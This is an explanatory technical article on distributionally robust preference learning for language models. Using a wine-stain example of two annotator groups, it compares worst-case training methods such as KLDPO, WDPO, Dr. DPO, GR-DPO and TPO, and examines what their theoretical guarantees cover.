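# Measuring distributional robustness in preference learning with benchmark scores and held-out groups

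## What is worst-case training on preference data?

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model to be more likely to write the kind of response annotators choose. Developers like comparisons because people find it easier to judge between two answers than to write an expert one. Training usually minimizes the average error over all comparisons in the dataset. In worst-case training, the developer instead specifies a range of populations or data sources the model might encounter and minimizes the error on whichever one the model handles worst. This is generally called distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

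The motive for worst-case training is that annotators and users are often different people, so a model that fits its annotators' preferences well may fit other people's badly. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that developers train on a fixed dataset, while users' preferences vary with region, demographic group and language, and change with social trends.

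### From a comparison to a loss

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one the annotator preferred. For example, the prompt might be "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" One response gives four short steps, the other explains the chemistry of tannins for half a page, and the annotator picks the short one.

To learn from such labels a developer needs a model of how people choose, and the popular one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and puts the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

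exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). Only the difference between the two rewards matters. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 2 means that about 88% of choices go to the response with the higher reward.

A reward model is a network that estimates the reward r. The developer fits it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the preference pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to write responses with a high estimated reward. A penalty of strength β keeps the model from moving too far from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage.

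Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Write π for the language model in training and π₀ for the reference model. The penalised problem has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

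Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it expensive even to estimate. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the margin

m = β · { log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] }

and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) on one pair is −log σ(m).

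In the wine stain example, let β be 0.1, and suppose training has raised the log-probability of the short response by 12 and lowered that of the long one by 8, both relative to the reference model. The margin is 0.1 × (12 + 8) = 2, and the loss is −log σ(2) = −log 0.881 = 0.127. If the annotator had picked the long response, the same model would have a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.127. Before training, π equals π₀, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

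Papers often report preference accuracy, the share of pairs that a model orders as the label does. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a pair with a margin of 0.01 counts the same as one with a margin of 2, even though the first pair's loss is 0.688, barely below its starting value of 0.693. A method can therefore lower the loss on a group without changing the accuracy on that group.

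### From the average to the worst case

Average-loss training looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average of this loss over all the pairs. That is a sensible target if the people and prompts in deployment resemble those in the data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how it can fail otherwise, using an example in which a majority prefers one response and a minority prefers the other.

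Suppose 90% of annotators are office workers, who all prefer the four short steps, and 10% are chemistry students, who all prefer the half page on tannins. The model has no information about which group is asking. The average loss is then smallest when σ(m) = 0.9, which is a margin of about 2.2 in favour of the short response. The loss is 0.105 for office workers and 2.303 for students, with an overall mean of 0.325. Preference accuracy is 100% for office workers, 0% for students and 90% overall.

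If the developer minimises the larger of the two losses instead, the best margin is 0 and each group has a loss of 0.693. The students' loss drops by about 70%, but the mean loss more than doubles because the model no longer favours either response. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the worst-case objective may be overly conservative and may reduce average performance. Their method, GR-DPO, reduces the conflict by adding a description of the group to the prompt, which lets the model favour the short response for office workers and the long one for students.

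The general form of the objective is

min over θ of { max over Q ∈ U of E[ℓ(θ; z)] }, with z sampled from Q

Here z is a preference pair, ℓ is its loss, Q is a probability distribution over preference pairs, and U is the ambiguity set, which contains the distributions the developer wants to protect against. One can read the training objective as a game in which the developer first picks the model, and an opponent who has seen the model then picks the distribution in U on which its expected loss is highest.

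*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), credits the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much a newsvendor should stock when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. The survey places DRO between two older traditions: stochastic programming, which minimises the expected loss under one distribution that it treats as known, and robust optimization, which guards against the single worst outcome and tends to be too cautious. DRO minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in U, so a single bizarre preference pair does not determine the result unless U includes distributions that give that pair a lot of probability.

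### Which distributions belong in the set

Everything now depends on U, and preference-learning papers build it in two main ways.

One way to choose the set of distributions for worst-case training is to use a ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the training distribution. At a radius of 0, the ball contains only the training distribution, and the objective becomes average-loss training. Which distributions count as near varies considerably among the common measures of distance.

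The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from the training distribution P is the sum of Q(z) · log [Q(z)/P(z)] over all pairs z. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to any pair that has zero probability under P, so a KL ball around P contains only distributions that reweight the pairs P already covers. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) treats this as a defect because the ball leaves out relevant distributions. For text, the restriction is severe if the ball is centred on the finite dataset, because hardly any future prompt repeats a training prompt word for word. Theorists usually centre the ball on the unknown distribution that generated the data and treat the dataset as an estimate of it, which makes the restriction milder.

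Total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. A radius of 0.1 lets the opponent move up to a tenth of the probability anywhere, including to outcomes that P lacks. But Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted version, which again allows only outcomes that P contains.

Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, with each amount moved weighted by how far it goes. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with new prompts if those prompts are close to old ones. The developer chooses how to measure the distance between prompts, and this choice determines which new prompts count as close.

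The other way to build U is to name groups in the training data and include every mixture of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this for image and text classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They argued that a general ball protects against many shifts but can lead to training a model for implausible distributions, whereas groups let the developer use prior knowledge of where models fail. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Minimising the worst-case loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimising the loss of the worst single group. In the stain example, the average-trained model has a loss of 1.204 on an even mixture and 2.303 on students alone.

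GR-DPO applies this set to the DPO loss. Ramesh and colleagues allow the groups to be either kinds of people or topics such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. The formula is the same in both cases, but training for the worst topic gives no guarantee for the worst-served community.

The table applies the measures to the invented population of 90% office workers and 10% students, with professional cleaners as a new group. The assumptions are that each record is labeled with its group and that only the group proportions change.

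| Population at deployment | KL divergence from training | Total variation distance | Mixture of the named groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% office workers, 50% students | 0.51 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 100% students | 2.30 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 81% office workers, 9% students, 10% cleaners | Infinite | 0.10 | No |

The population with the cleaners is the closest to the training data under total variation, but no KL ball of finite radius contains it. A claim of robustness "within a ball" therefore means little without the choice of divergence and the radius.

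### What can change between training and use

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), a method that guards against several shifts at once, splits the probability of a preference pair into factors. The first factor is the group's proportion in the population. The group then determines which prompts are likely, the prompt determines which two responses appear, and the group, prompt and responses together determine which response wins. Three of these factors each correspond to a different kind of shift.

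- **Mixture shift** changes the proportions of known groups. Term begins, a university recommends the chatbot, and chemistry students go from a tenth of its users to half.
- **Prompt shift** changes which prompts occur. In December the same office workers ask about candle wax on tablecloths and stop asking about wine on shirts.
- **Preference shift** changes which response people prefer for the same prompt and the same two responses. After a few ruined shirts the office workers come to favour the long explanation.

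Jian and Yang hold fixed the remaining factor, the pair of responses, because an existing dataset already contains its responses. A deployed model writes new responses, so their set does not cover every change that occurs in deployment.

The boundaries between kinds of shift also depend on what the data records. If nobody noted who was a student, the September change appears as a preference shift, because the share of people who like the short answer falls from 90% to 50% for the same prompt and responses. Xu and colleagues work without group labels and put a single KL or Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preference labels, so one radius has to cover all kinds of shift. Jian and Yang use a separate radius for each kind.

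Other methods guard against only one kind of shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball to guard against prompt shift. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) holds prompts and responses fixed and lets only the preferences vary. The rationale is that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses, while human preferences stay noisy however much data one collects. This is reasonable as a point about estimation, but less convincing for prompt shift over time, because a larger sample of last year's prompts does not show what people will ask next year.

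### Held-out examples and unseen groups

When a paper reports good performance "on held-out groups", the phrase can refer to either of two different tests. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs from annotators in each of five countries. A researcher can set aside 200 pairs from every country, train on the other 4,000 and test on the pairs set aside. These are held-out examples, which are new pairs from countries included in training. Or the researcher can train on four countries and test on the fifth, which is then an unseen group.

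*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, distinguishes between two problems, which it calls subpopulation shift and domain generalization. In subpopulation shift, every test group also occurs in training and only the proportions differ. One dataset, for example, contains online comments that mention various demographic groups, some of them rare in the training data, and the aim is high accuracy on every group. In domain generalization, the training and test groups do not overlap. The tumour detection dataset, for example, has training slides from some hospitals and test slides from another. Researchers tend to report results for the worst group in subpopulation shift and the average error in domain generalization.

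A robust objective lowers the worst group's loss on the training data, but Sagawa and colleagues stress that a group's low training loss may not carry over to new examples from that group. Held-out examples from the same groups show whether it does. A good result on them is not direct evidence about a fifth country that was not in the training data.

For a group to count as unseen, its data must also stay out of model selection. A developer who tries ten radii and keeps the one that scores best on the fifth country has used that country, even if the model never trained on its data. A group with a handful of training examples is a borderline case, which Koh and colleagues treat as a hybrid. They also warn that no model can generalise to arbitrary shifts, and that the problem becomes tractable only when the new groups resemble the old ones. How much resemblance a worst-case objective needs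 depends on the ambiguity set.

A developer who trains on the worst case claims that the expected preference loss stays tolerable on every distribution in U. As part of their evidence, both Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang report scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public suite of six tests that includes mathematics and instruction following. Each test is a fixed collection of items that may not resemble any distribution in U, and its score is an average of task results that doesn't include preference loss. It is therefore unclear how much a score on one of these tests can show about the worst-case loss across U.

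## How do the robust methods turn the worst case into a loss?

Worst-case training requires computing the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, but the developer has data from only one of them. In many minimax problems, the two players can alternate small gradient steps. Xu and colleagues explain that this does not work directly here because the opponent's distribution has no parameters to adjust and there are no samples from the other distributions in the set. Every method therefore replaces the inner maximum with something computable from the training pairs, such as a set of weights or a penalty. The trained model can only be robust to what this substitute captures, which is sometimes much less than the full ambiguity set.

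The substitutes differ mainly in what the opponent can change: the weight of each pair, the text, the labels, the group proportions, or the reward.

### Changing how much each pair counts

KLDPO is Xu and colleagues' method for a KL ball. In training, the ball sits around the dataset, so the opponent can only reweight the existing pairs. Given n pairs with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the opponent picks weights that sum to 1 and maximise Σ wᵢℓᵢ, while the divergence from equal weights, Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ), stays within the radius. Put a multiplier τ on the radius constraint and set the derivative to zero, and log wᵢ equals ℓᵢ/τ plus a constant. The worst-case weights are therefore

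wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

At each step the algorithm computes the losses, turns them into weights and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

For example, suppose three pairs have losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5. A loss above 0.693 means the model orders the pair against its label, so this model gets the first pair right, is almost undecided on the second and gets the third clearly wrong. At τ = 1, the exponentials are 1.35, 2.01 and 4.48, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.17, 0.26 and 0.57. The weighted loss is 1.09, compared with a plain mean of 0.83.

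In the exact solution, the radius determines τ, which acts as a temperature, but in the algorithm the developer fixes τ and never computes a radius. The weights above have a KL divergence of 0.127 from equal weights. If training lowers the losses to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the same τ gives weights of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, with a divergence of only 0.003. The radius shrinks by a factor of almost 40 while τ stays the same, so a model trained at a fixed τ has no single radius for a tester to check.

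The temperatures in Xu and colleagues' leaderboard experiments range from 0.1 down to 0.005. At 0.1, the pair with a loss of 1.5 gets 99.97% of the weight. At 0.005, the formula as printed gives a pair about 22,000 times the weight of another whose loss is 0.05 lower. Training then comes close to minimising the loss on the single worst pair in each batch, so one bizarre pair can still determine the result.

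A gentler setting, τ = 1, reduces the students' loss in the wine stain example, where average-loss training settled on a margin of 2.2 in favour of the short response. At that margin, KLDPO raises the students' share of the weight from 10% to 50%, which pulls the margin down. As the margin shrinks, the students' loss and weight fall too, until training settles at a margin of 1.10 and a student weight of 25%. The students' loss has then dropped from 2.30 to 1.39, but their preference accuracy is still 0% because the model still favours the short response.

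KLDPO needs no group labels, so it guards against mixture shift even between groups that nobody recorded. It covers prompt shift only among prompts already in the dataset, and preference shift only where the dataset contains people who disagree.

A total variation ball gives a simpler rule. If the opponent can only reweight pairs in the data, the worst case moves probability from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest. With a radius of 0.1, the weights on the three pairs become 0.23, 0.33 and 0.43, and the expected loss rises by 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.3) = 0.12. The middle pair keeps its weight, whereas the KL opponent changes all three weights. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and colleagues use total variation sets to build robust versions of RLHF and DPO. They target prompt shift, so their opponent moves probability between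 prompts but does not change the labels.

### Weights that run the other way

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also put a KL ball around the dataset and also arrive at exponential weights. Their concern is bad data. By pairwise noise they mean pairs whose label is the wrong way round, for example because an annotator clicked the wrong button. Their method, Dr. DPO (short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO"), minimises

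−β′ log [ (1/n) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/β′) ]

with a temperature β′ that they set to 1 by default. The gradient of this loss weights each pair in proportion to exp(−ℓᵢ/β′). The minus sign makes the method the opposite of KLDPO: it gives less weight to the pairs with the highest losses.

| Weighting | Pair with loss 0.3 | Pair with loss 0.7 | Pair with loss 1.5 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
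| Total variation ball, radius 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The reversal enters at the start of the derivation, where Wu and colleagues maximise the expected log-likelihood over the ball. Log-likelihood is the loss with its sign changed, so this finds the distribution on which the model does best rather than worst. In their own illustration, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second has a flipped label. With β′ = 0.1 and weights scaled to average 1, the pairs get weights of about 2.0 and 0.0. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a worst-case distribution, but no other distribution at that distance or closer gives a lower loss.

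The Dr. DPO paper also shows that the loss on what it calls an "ideal" distribution, one that ranks every pair correctly, is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. No such bound could hold for every distribution in the ball, because the ball includes the training distribution. In the three-pair example, the mean loss on the training distribution is 0.83, which is higher than the Dr. DPO loss of 0.72.

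Dr. DPO's weighting makes sense as a defence against labelling errors. Ordinary DPO updates the model most strongly on the pairs it gets wrong, because each pair's update is weighted in proportion to σ(−m), where m is the margin. A pair with a loss of 1.5 therefore gets 3 times the weight of a pair with a loss of 0.3. If the first pair is mislabelled, DPO trains the model strongly towards the error. Dr. DPO cuts the ratio to 0.9, and KLDPO raises it to about 10. Wu and colleagues' tests with deliberately swapped labels favour Dr. DPO, their own method.

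In the wine stain example, the Dr. DPO loss with β′ = 1 is −log(0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model assigns to a preference for the short response. This loss keeps falling as p rises to 1, so the optimal margin is infinite, whereas average-loss training stopped at a margin of 2.2. The students' loss therefore grows without limit, because Dr. DPO treats their preferences as if they were clicking errors.

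KLDPO and Dr. DPO are both called "distributionally robust", but they do opposite things to the same pair. KLDPO lowers the loss on the pairs the model handles worst, while Dr. DPO gives those pairs little influence on the model. Jian and Yang compare robust methods by the shifts they address, and they credit Dr. DPO with a component for preference shift. That is fair if the shift consists of noise in the training labels, but Dr. DPO is unsuitable if a tenth of the users really do want the long answer. For a single prompt without annotator identities, the developer can't tell from the data which is the case, because a tenth of the labels disagree either way. With identities, the developer could check whether the same people keep disagreeing.

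Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary DPO is already robust to "pointwise" noise, meaning poor responses in the data behind the reference model. They read DPO as a search within a radius η of the reference model, with β = √(V/2η), where V is the variance of the reward under that model. If V is 1, a β of 0.1 corresponds to a radius of 50, and a β of 1 to a radius of 0.5. A smaller β allows a wider search, which fits the intuition that a developer who distrusts the reference model should choose a small β. But the search again looks for the distribution with the highest reward within the radius, and it considers only distributions over the model's possible responses, so a small β does not protect against a new population of users.

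### Moving the text

A Wasserstein opponent can move the examples themselves. Suppose it may shift every example a little, with a limit ρ on the root-mean-square distance. For a small step, the loss on an example rises by roughly the length of the step times the slope of the loss in that direction. The opponent gains most by moving each example straight up its own slope, and farther where the slope is steeper. The worst-case loss is then approximately

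mean loss + ρ · √[ (1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖² ]

where ∇ℓ(zᵢ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the example, with the model's parameters held fixed. If three pairs have gradients of length 1, 2 and 5 and ρ is 0.01, the root-mean-square gradient is √10, or 3.16, and the penalty is 0.032. The opponent moves the third pair five times as far as the first.

Xu and colleagues minimise this sum in their Wasserstein method, WDPO, and justify it with a 2022 theorem by Gao and others. As Xu and colleagues state it, when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, the exact worst-case problem and the penalised one differ only by a term of order 1/n. The difference therefore shrinks faster than the radius as the sample grows.

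The theorem assumes a radius that shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as the sampling error in an average, so it deals with shifts of about the size that chance alone produces in a finite dataset. A new population of users lies at a fixed distance from the old one, so the ball eventually excludes it as the developer collects more data from the old population. The theorem does not guarantee that the penalty matches the worst case in a ball of fixed radius wide enough to include the new users. Xu and colleagues train with a fixed coefficient of 0.005 or 0.01, and a developer cannot tell from the training run alone how large a shift this covers.

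This also makes WDPO hard to distinguish from ordinary regularisation. Its computation includes no worst-case distribution, and a developer might add the same penalty just to make the model less sensitive to small changes in wording. If WDPO beats DPO on a test, protection against distribution shift and a general reduction in overfitting would explain the result equally well. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare WDPO with other regularisers of similar strength, or test it on populations at known distances from the training data.

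A prompt is a string of discrete tokens, so a gradient can be taken only with respect to a continuous stand-in, such as the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model. The label is also discrete, and a very small step cannot flip it. Although Xu and colleagues define their ball over prompts, responses and labels together, the penalty therefore handles changes in wording much better than changes in people's preferences.

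TPO, Jian and Yang's method, searches explicitly for a worst-case prompt. For each training pair, it adds a perturbation δ to the prompt's embedding, starting from zero, and takes several gradient steps to increase the loss minus (γ/2)‖δ‖², where γ controls how strongly larger perturbations are penalised. After each step, it pulls δ back within the limit ‖δ‖² ≤ 2ρ. The model then trains on the perturbed prompt with the original two responses. This limit applies to each prompt separately, whereas a true Wasserstein ball limits only the average movement across prompts, so one prompt could move a long way if the others stayed in place. Jian and Yang also fix γ in advance because optimising it at every step would take too much computation.

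Both methods guard against prompt shift within a short distance of the old prompts. A question about wine on a blouse is probably close to the question about wine on a shirt, but a question about candle wax on a tablecloth may not be. A perturbed embedding also need not correspond to any sentence a person would type.

### Flipping the labels

TPO handles preference shift separately, by letting the opponent flip labels. For each pair the opponent may reverse the label with a probability q of at most ρ. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) when the label stands and log(1 + eᵐ) when it is reversed. The second expression equals the first plus m, so the expected loss is

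log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + q·m

If the margin is positive, the opponent flips the label as often as allowed, so q = ρ. If the margin is negative, the model already ranks the pair against the label, so a flip would lower the loss and q = 0. The robust loss is therefore the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty of ρ times the margin, applied only when the margin is positive.

That penalty gives every pair a finite target. For m > 0 the derivative is −1/(1 + eᵐ) + ρ, which is zero when 1 + eᵐ = 1/ρ, so the best margin is

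m* = log[(1 − ρ)/ρ]

The target margin is log 19 = 2.94 at ρ = 0.05 and 4.60 at ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0 it is infinite, as in plain DPO, where a larger margin always lowers the loss on a pair that nobody contradicts. From ρ = 0.5 upwards, the penalty outweighs any gain from a positive margin, so the target is 0 and the model learns no preference.

At ρ = 0.1 the target is 2.2, the same margin that average-loss training reached when a tenth of the annotators disagreed. The two match because, for positive margins, the robust loss equals (1 − ρ) log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ρ log(1 + eᵐ), which is the average loss on a dataset where a share ρ of people choose the other response. Training on labels softened in this way is called label smoothing. As with WDPO, the worst case becomes a regulariser that developers might use for other reasons. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared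 loss, also has a finite target margin. In the notation used here, it is 0.5 for any value of β, the same target as TPO with a ρ of about 0.38.

The penalty limits how much the loss rises when preferences shift, but it doesn't teach the model the new preference. Suppose the office workers come to favour the long explanation. A model with a margin of 10 for the short response then has a loss of 10 on their choices. A model whose margin stopped at 2.94 has a loss of only 3.00, but both models still rank all of these pairs wrongly.

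### Changing the proportions of groups

For developers who know which group each pair came from, Ramesh and colleagues have a more targeted method. GR-DPO keeps one weight per group and raises the weights of the groups that do badly. It draws a training pair at random, with loss ℓ, from a group that supplies N_g of the N pairs. It multiplies that group's weight by

exp(η · (N/N_g) · ℓ)

where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Then it takes a gradient step on the pair's loss, scaled by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

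Suppose the dataset has 900 pairs from office workers and 100 from students, with equal starting weights and η = 0.01. A student pair with a loss of 2.303 multiplies the students' weight by exp(0.01 × 10 × 2.303) = 1.26, and rescaling brings the weight from 0.50 to 0.56. An office worker's pair with a loss of 0.105 multiplies its group's weight by only 1.001. Student pairs are drawn a ninth as often, but the factor N/N_g compensates, so the weights depend on each group's mean loss. If the losses stayed fixed, the students would hold about 90% of the weight after 100 draws. In fact the losses change, because the model moves towards the students' preferences as their weight grows. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, the process settles at a margin of 0 with half of the weight on each group.

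A simpler correction weights each pair by the inverse of its group's size. That compensates for a small group, but it doesn't help a group that is large and hard to learn. GR-DPO's weights account for both a group's size and how hard it is to learn.

The method also puts the group's name in the prompt, which keeps the groups from competing over the same margin. But a model trained on the average loss could also learn a separate answer for each group from the same labelled prompts, given enough data. A comparison that gives the names only to the robust model would therefore not isolate the effect of the weights. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and about equally difficult. They also offer a variant with a parameter that trades worst-group performance against the average, and a version built on IPO.

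GR-DPO guards against any shift in the mixture of the named groups, because its opponent may choose any mixture. TPO's opponent may move at most a set share of the total weight away from the training proportions. With a limit of 0.1 in the wine stain example, the students' weight can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.2. The best margin without group names is then log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, between the 2.2 of average-loss training and the 0 of the full worst case.

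In each round, TPO perturbs the prompt embeddings, computes each group's loss with the margin penalty included, raises the weights of the groups with high losses, and updates the model. The opponent can choose labels, prompts and proportions separately because each has its own limit. This makes the calculation tractable, but it also means that in the worst case all three go wrong at once, each as far as its limit allows.

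### Changing the reward

Apart from Dr. DPO, the methods so far judge a model by its absolute loss in the worst case. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use regret instead: the gap between the reward a policy earns and the reward the best policy would have earned, had the developer known the true rewards in advance. A policy here is simply the model's distribution over responses. The ambiguity set contains reward functions near the learned reward model, and the objective is

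min over π of { max over r of [ max over π′ of J(π′, r) − J(π, r) ] }

where J(π, r) is the expected reward of policy π under reward function r.

Suppose a reward model scores three responses to a prompt at 2.0, 1.6 and 0.5, and the true scores may differ from these by a total of 1. An ordinary worst-case objective maximises the lowest possible expected reward. In the worst case, the full 1 is subtracted from whichever response has the most probability. The best policy therefore splits its probability evenly between the first two responses, which guarantees an expected reward of 1.3. It gives them equal probability even though the reward model scores the first one higher.

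Under the regret objective, the opponent prefers to raise the score of a response that the policy rarely chooses, because the policy then misses a good response. The best defence chooses the first response with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Its worst-case regret is 0.42, compared with 0.70 for an even split and 0.60 for always choosing the first response. Wang and colleagues call the general solution water-filling. As the allowed error grows, more responses receive some probability, in order of their scores, and for very large errors the policy becomes uniform.

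A language model can write too many different responses to list, so the practical algorithm samples some and adds a bonus to their rewards. The bonus is largest for responses that score well but have a low probability under the current policy. Wang and colleagues replace the exact maximum with a smooth approximation that they can estimate from the samples. They also allow a larger error as the policy moves away from the reference model, because they expect the reward model to be less reliable on responses unlike its training data.

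The shift here is a gap between the learned reward and what people actually want, while the distribution of prompts stays the same. This is closest to preference shift, but it is a shift in the average preference. Expected reward is linear, so the objective depends on users only through their mean reward for each response. Suppose that office workers value the short answer at 1 and the long one at 0, and students the reverse. With nine office workers to every student, the mean reward is 0.9 for the short answer and 0.1 for the long one. For any allowed error up to 0.8, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret always gives everyone the short answer.

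## When does robust training protect a group it never saw?

Suppose one of these methods finishes training with a low worst-case loss, and the developer concludes that the model will suit professional cleaners, who contributed no data. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The worst-case loss is low for the populations behind the data, as well as for the data itself.
2. The cleaners' preference pairs follow a distribution inside the ambiguity set.
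3. A low loss means that the model orders few pairs wrongly.
4. A model that orders pairs correctly also writes better responses.

The model may happen to suit the cleaners even if a premise fails, but then the training loss is no reason to expect it.

### From the training data to the population

Xu and colleagues, and also Jian and Yang, prove convergence theorems for their methods. The theorems compare the parameters that minimise the worst-case loss computed from n training pairs with those that would minimise it if the developer knew the true training distribution. For WDPO and KLDPO, Xu and colleagues prove that the distance between the two sets of parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs. For plain DPO they prove a rate of n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes 4 times as many.

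The slower rate comes from how the bound is proved. Xu and colleagues first show that the worst-case loss on the sample is within order n^(−1/2) of its population value. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from that minimum, so an error of ε in the loss allows an error of order √ε in the parameters. With 10,000 pairs, a loss error of order 0.01 allows a parameter error of order 0.1. For plain DPO, they can work directly with the gradient of the loss. That argument fails in the robust case because the gradient of the worst-case loss is not the worst case of the gradients. They leave open whether a better rate is possible.

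The theorems rest on two main assumptions. The first is that the policy is log-linear, meaning that the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ is a fixed list of d features and training adjusts only their weights θ. The second is data coverage, meaning that under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the two responses in a pair differ, on average, by some minimum amount λ in every direction of the feature space. The bound on the squared distance is proportional to 1/λ, so enlarging the ambiguity set can loosen the bound by lowering λ. For example, if response length is a feature and the set grows to include a population whose two responses always have equal length, λ is zero and the bound is infinite.

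The constants are also very large. With β = 0.1, 400 features and a limit on θ that allows margins up to 4, λ can be at most 0.01 under the paper's scaling of the features. At 95% confidence, the WDPO bound then requires about 950 million pairs before it drops below the largest distance that the limit on θ already allows. The KLDPO bound contains a further factor that grows exponentially as the temperature τ falls. At τ = 0.1, the highest temperature in the leaderboard experiments, this factor multiplies the bound on the squared distance by about 500 million. Bounds like these usually describe how an error falls with more data but predict its size poorly, so these numbers aren't evidence that the trained models are bad. But a developer can't use the bounds to certify a particular model.

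Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, also point out a gap in the proof. Xu and colleagues show that the sample loss is close to the population loss for parameters fixed in advance, then apply this result to the trained parameters, which depend on the sample. Because training selects parameters that fit the sample, their sample loss tends to be lower than their population loss. The usual fix is a covering argument, which controls the error for all candidate parameters at once. Sahu and Wells give one for their own method, and their bound shows the dependence on d explicitly, whereas in the earlier bound it is contained in λ.

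Sahu and Wells's method, DRO-REBEL, samples two responses from the current model and trains the model to match the difference between the responses' rewards. For the Wasserstein and KL versions, they prove that the squared parameter error is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors and under further regularity conditions. This restores the n^(−1/2) rate of non-robust training. In their introduction they extend the result to WDPO and KLDPO, but after the proofs they write only that the analysis should carry over if strong convexity and the covering conditions hold for the DPO loss.

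Jian and Yang prove a rate of n_min^(−1/4) for a version of TPO with a fixed penalty on prompt perturbations, where n_min is the number of pairs in the smallest group. In a dataset with 900 pairs from office workers and 100 from students, this term is 0.32. Adding 9,000 pairs from office workers leaves it at 0.32, while adding 300 from students lowers it to 0.22. The theorem has no term for the cleaners, who have no pairs in the dataset.

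All these results concern the distance to the robust minimiser, which may itself be a poor model. In the wine stain example without group names, the robust minimiser has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693 for everyone, and more data only brings the model closer to it.

### New groups made of old ones

When the ambiguity set consists of all mixtures of the named groups, the guarantee covers any new population that is such a mixture. Suppose a model has losses of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.62 on three groups. Its loss on a new population with half its members from the first group and a quarter from each of the others is about 0.49, and its loss on any mixture of the three is at most 0.62.

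The guarantee requires every part of the new population to behave like an old group, with the same prompts, responses and preferences. It weakens gradually if this is only roughly true. If 90% of the new population is a mixture of old groups and the other 10% has a loss of 3, the overall loss is at most 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.86. A model trained with GR-DPO has learned from prompts marked with group names, such as "student" or "office worker", so the bound covers new people only if their prompts are marked with the name of the old group they behave like. A prompt marked "cleaner" would be new to the model, and the bound would not cover it.

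A group that disagrees with the labels can fall well outside the mixtures. Suppose the model has a margin of 2 on every pair, which gives a loss of 0.127, and a new group has the same prompts and responses but reverses 30% of the labels. Each reversal adds 2 to a pair's loss, so the group's average loss is 0.127 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.727. This is higher than the loss of a model with no preferences, which is 0.693.

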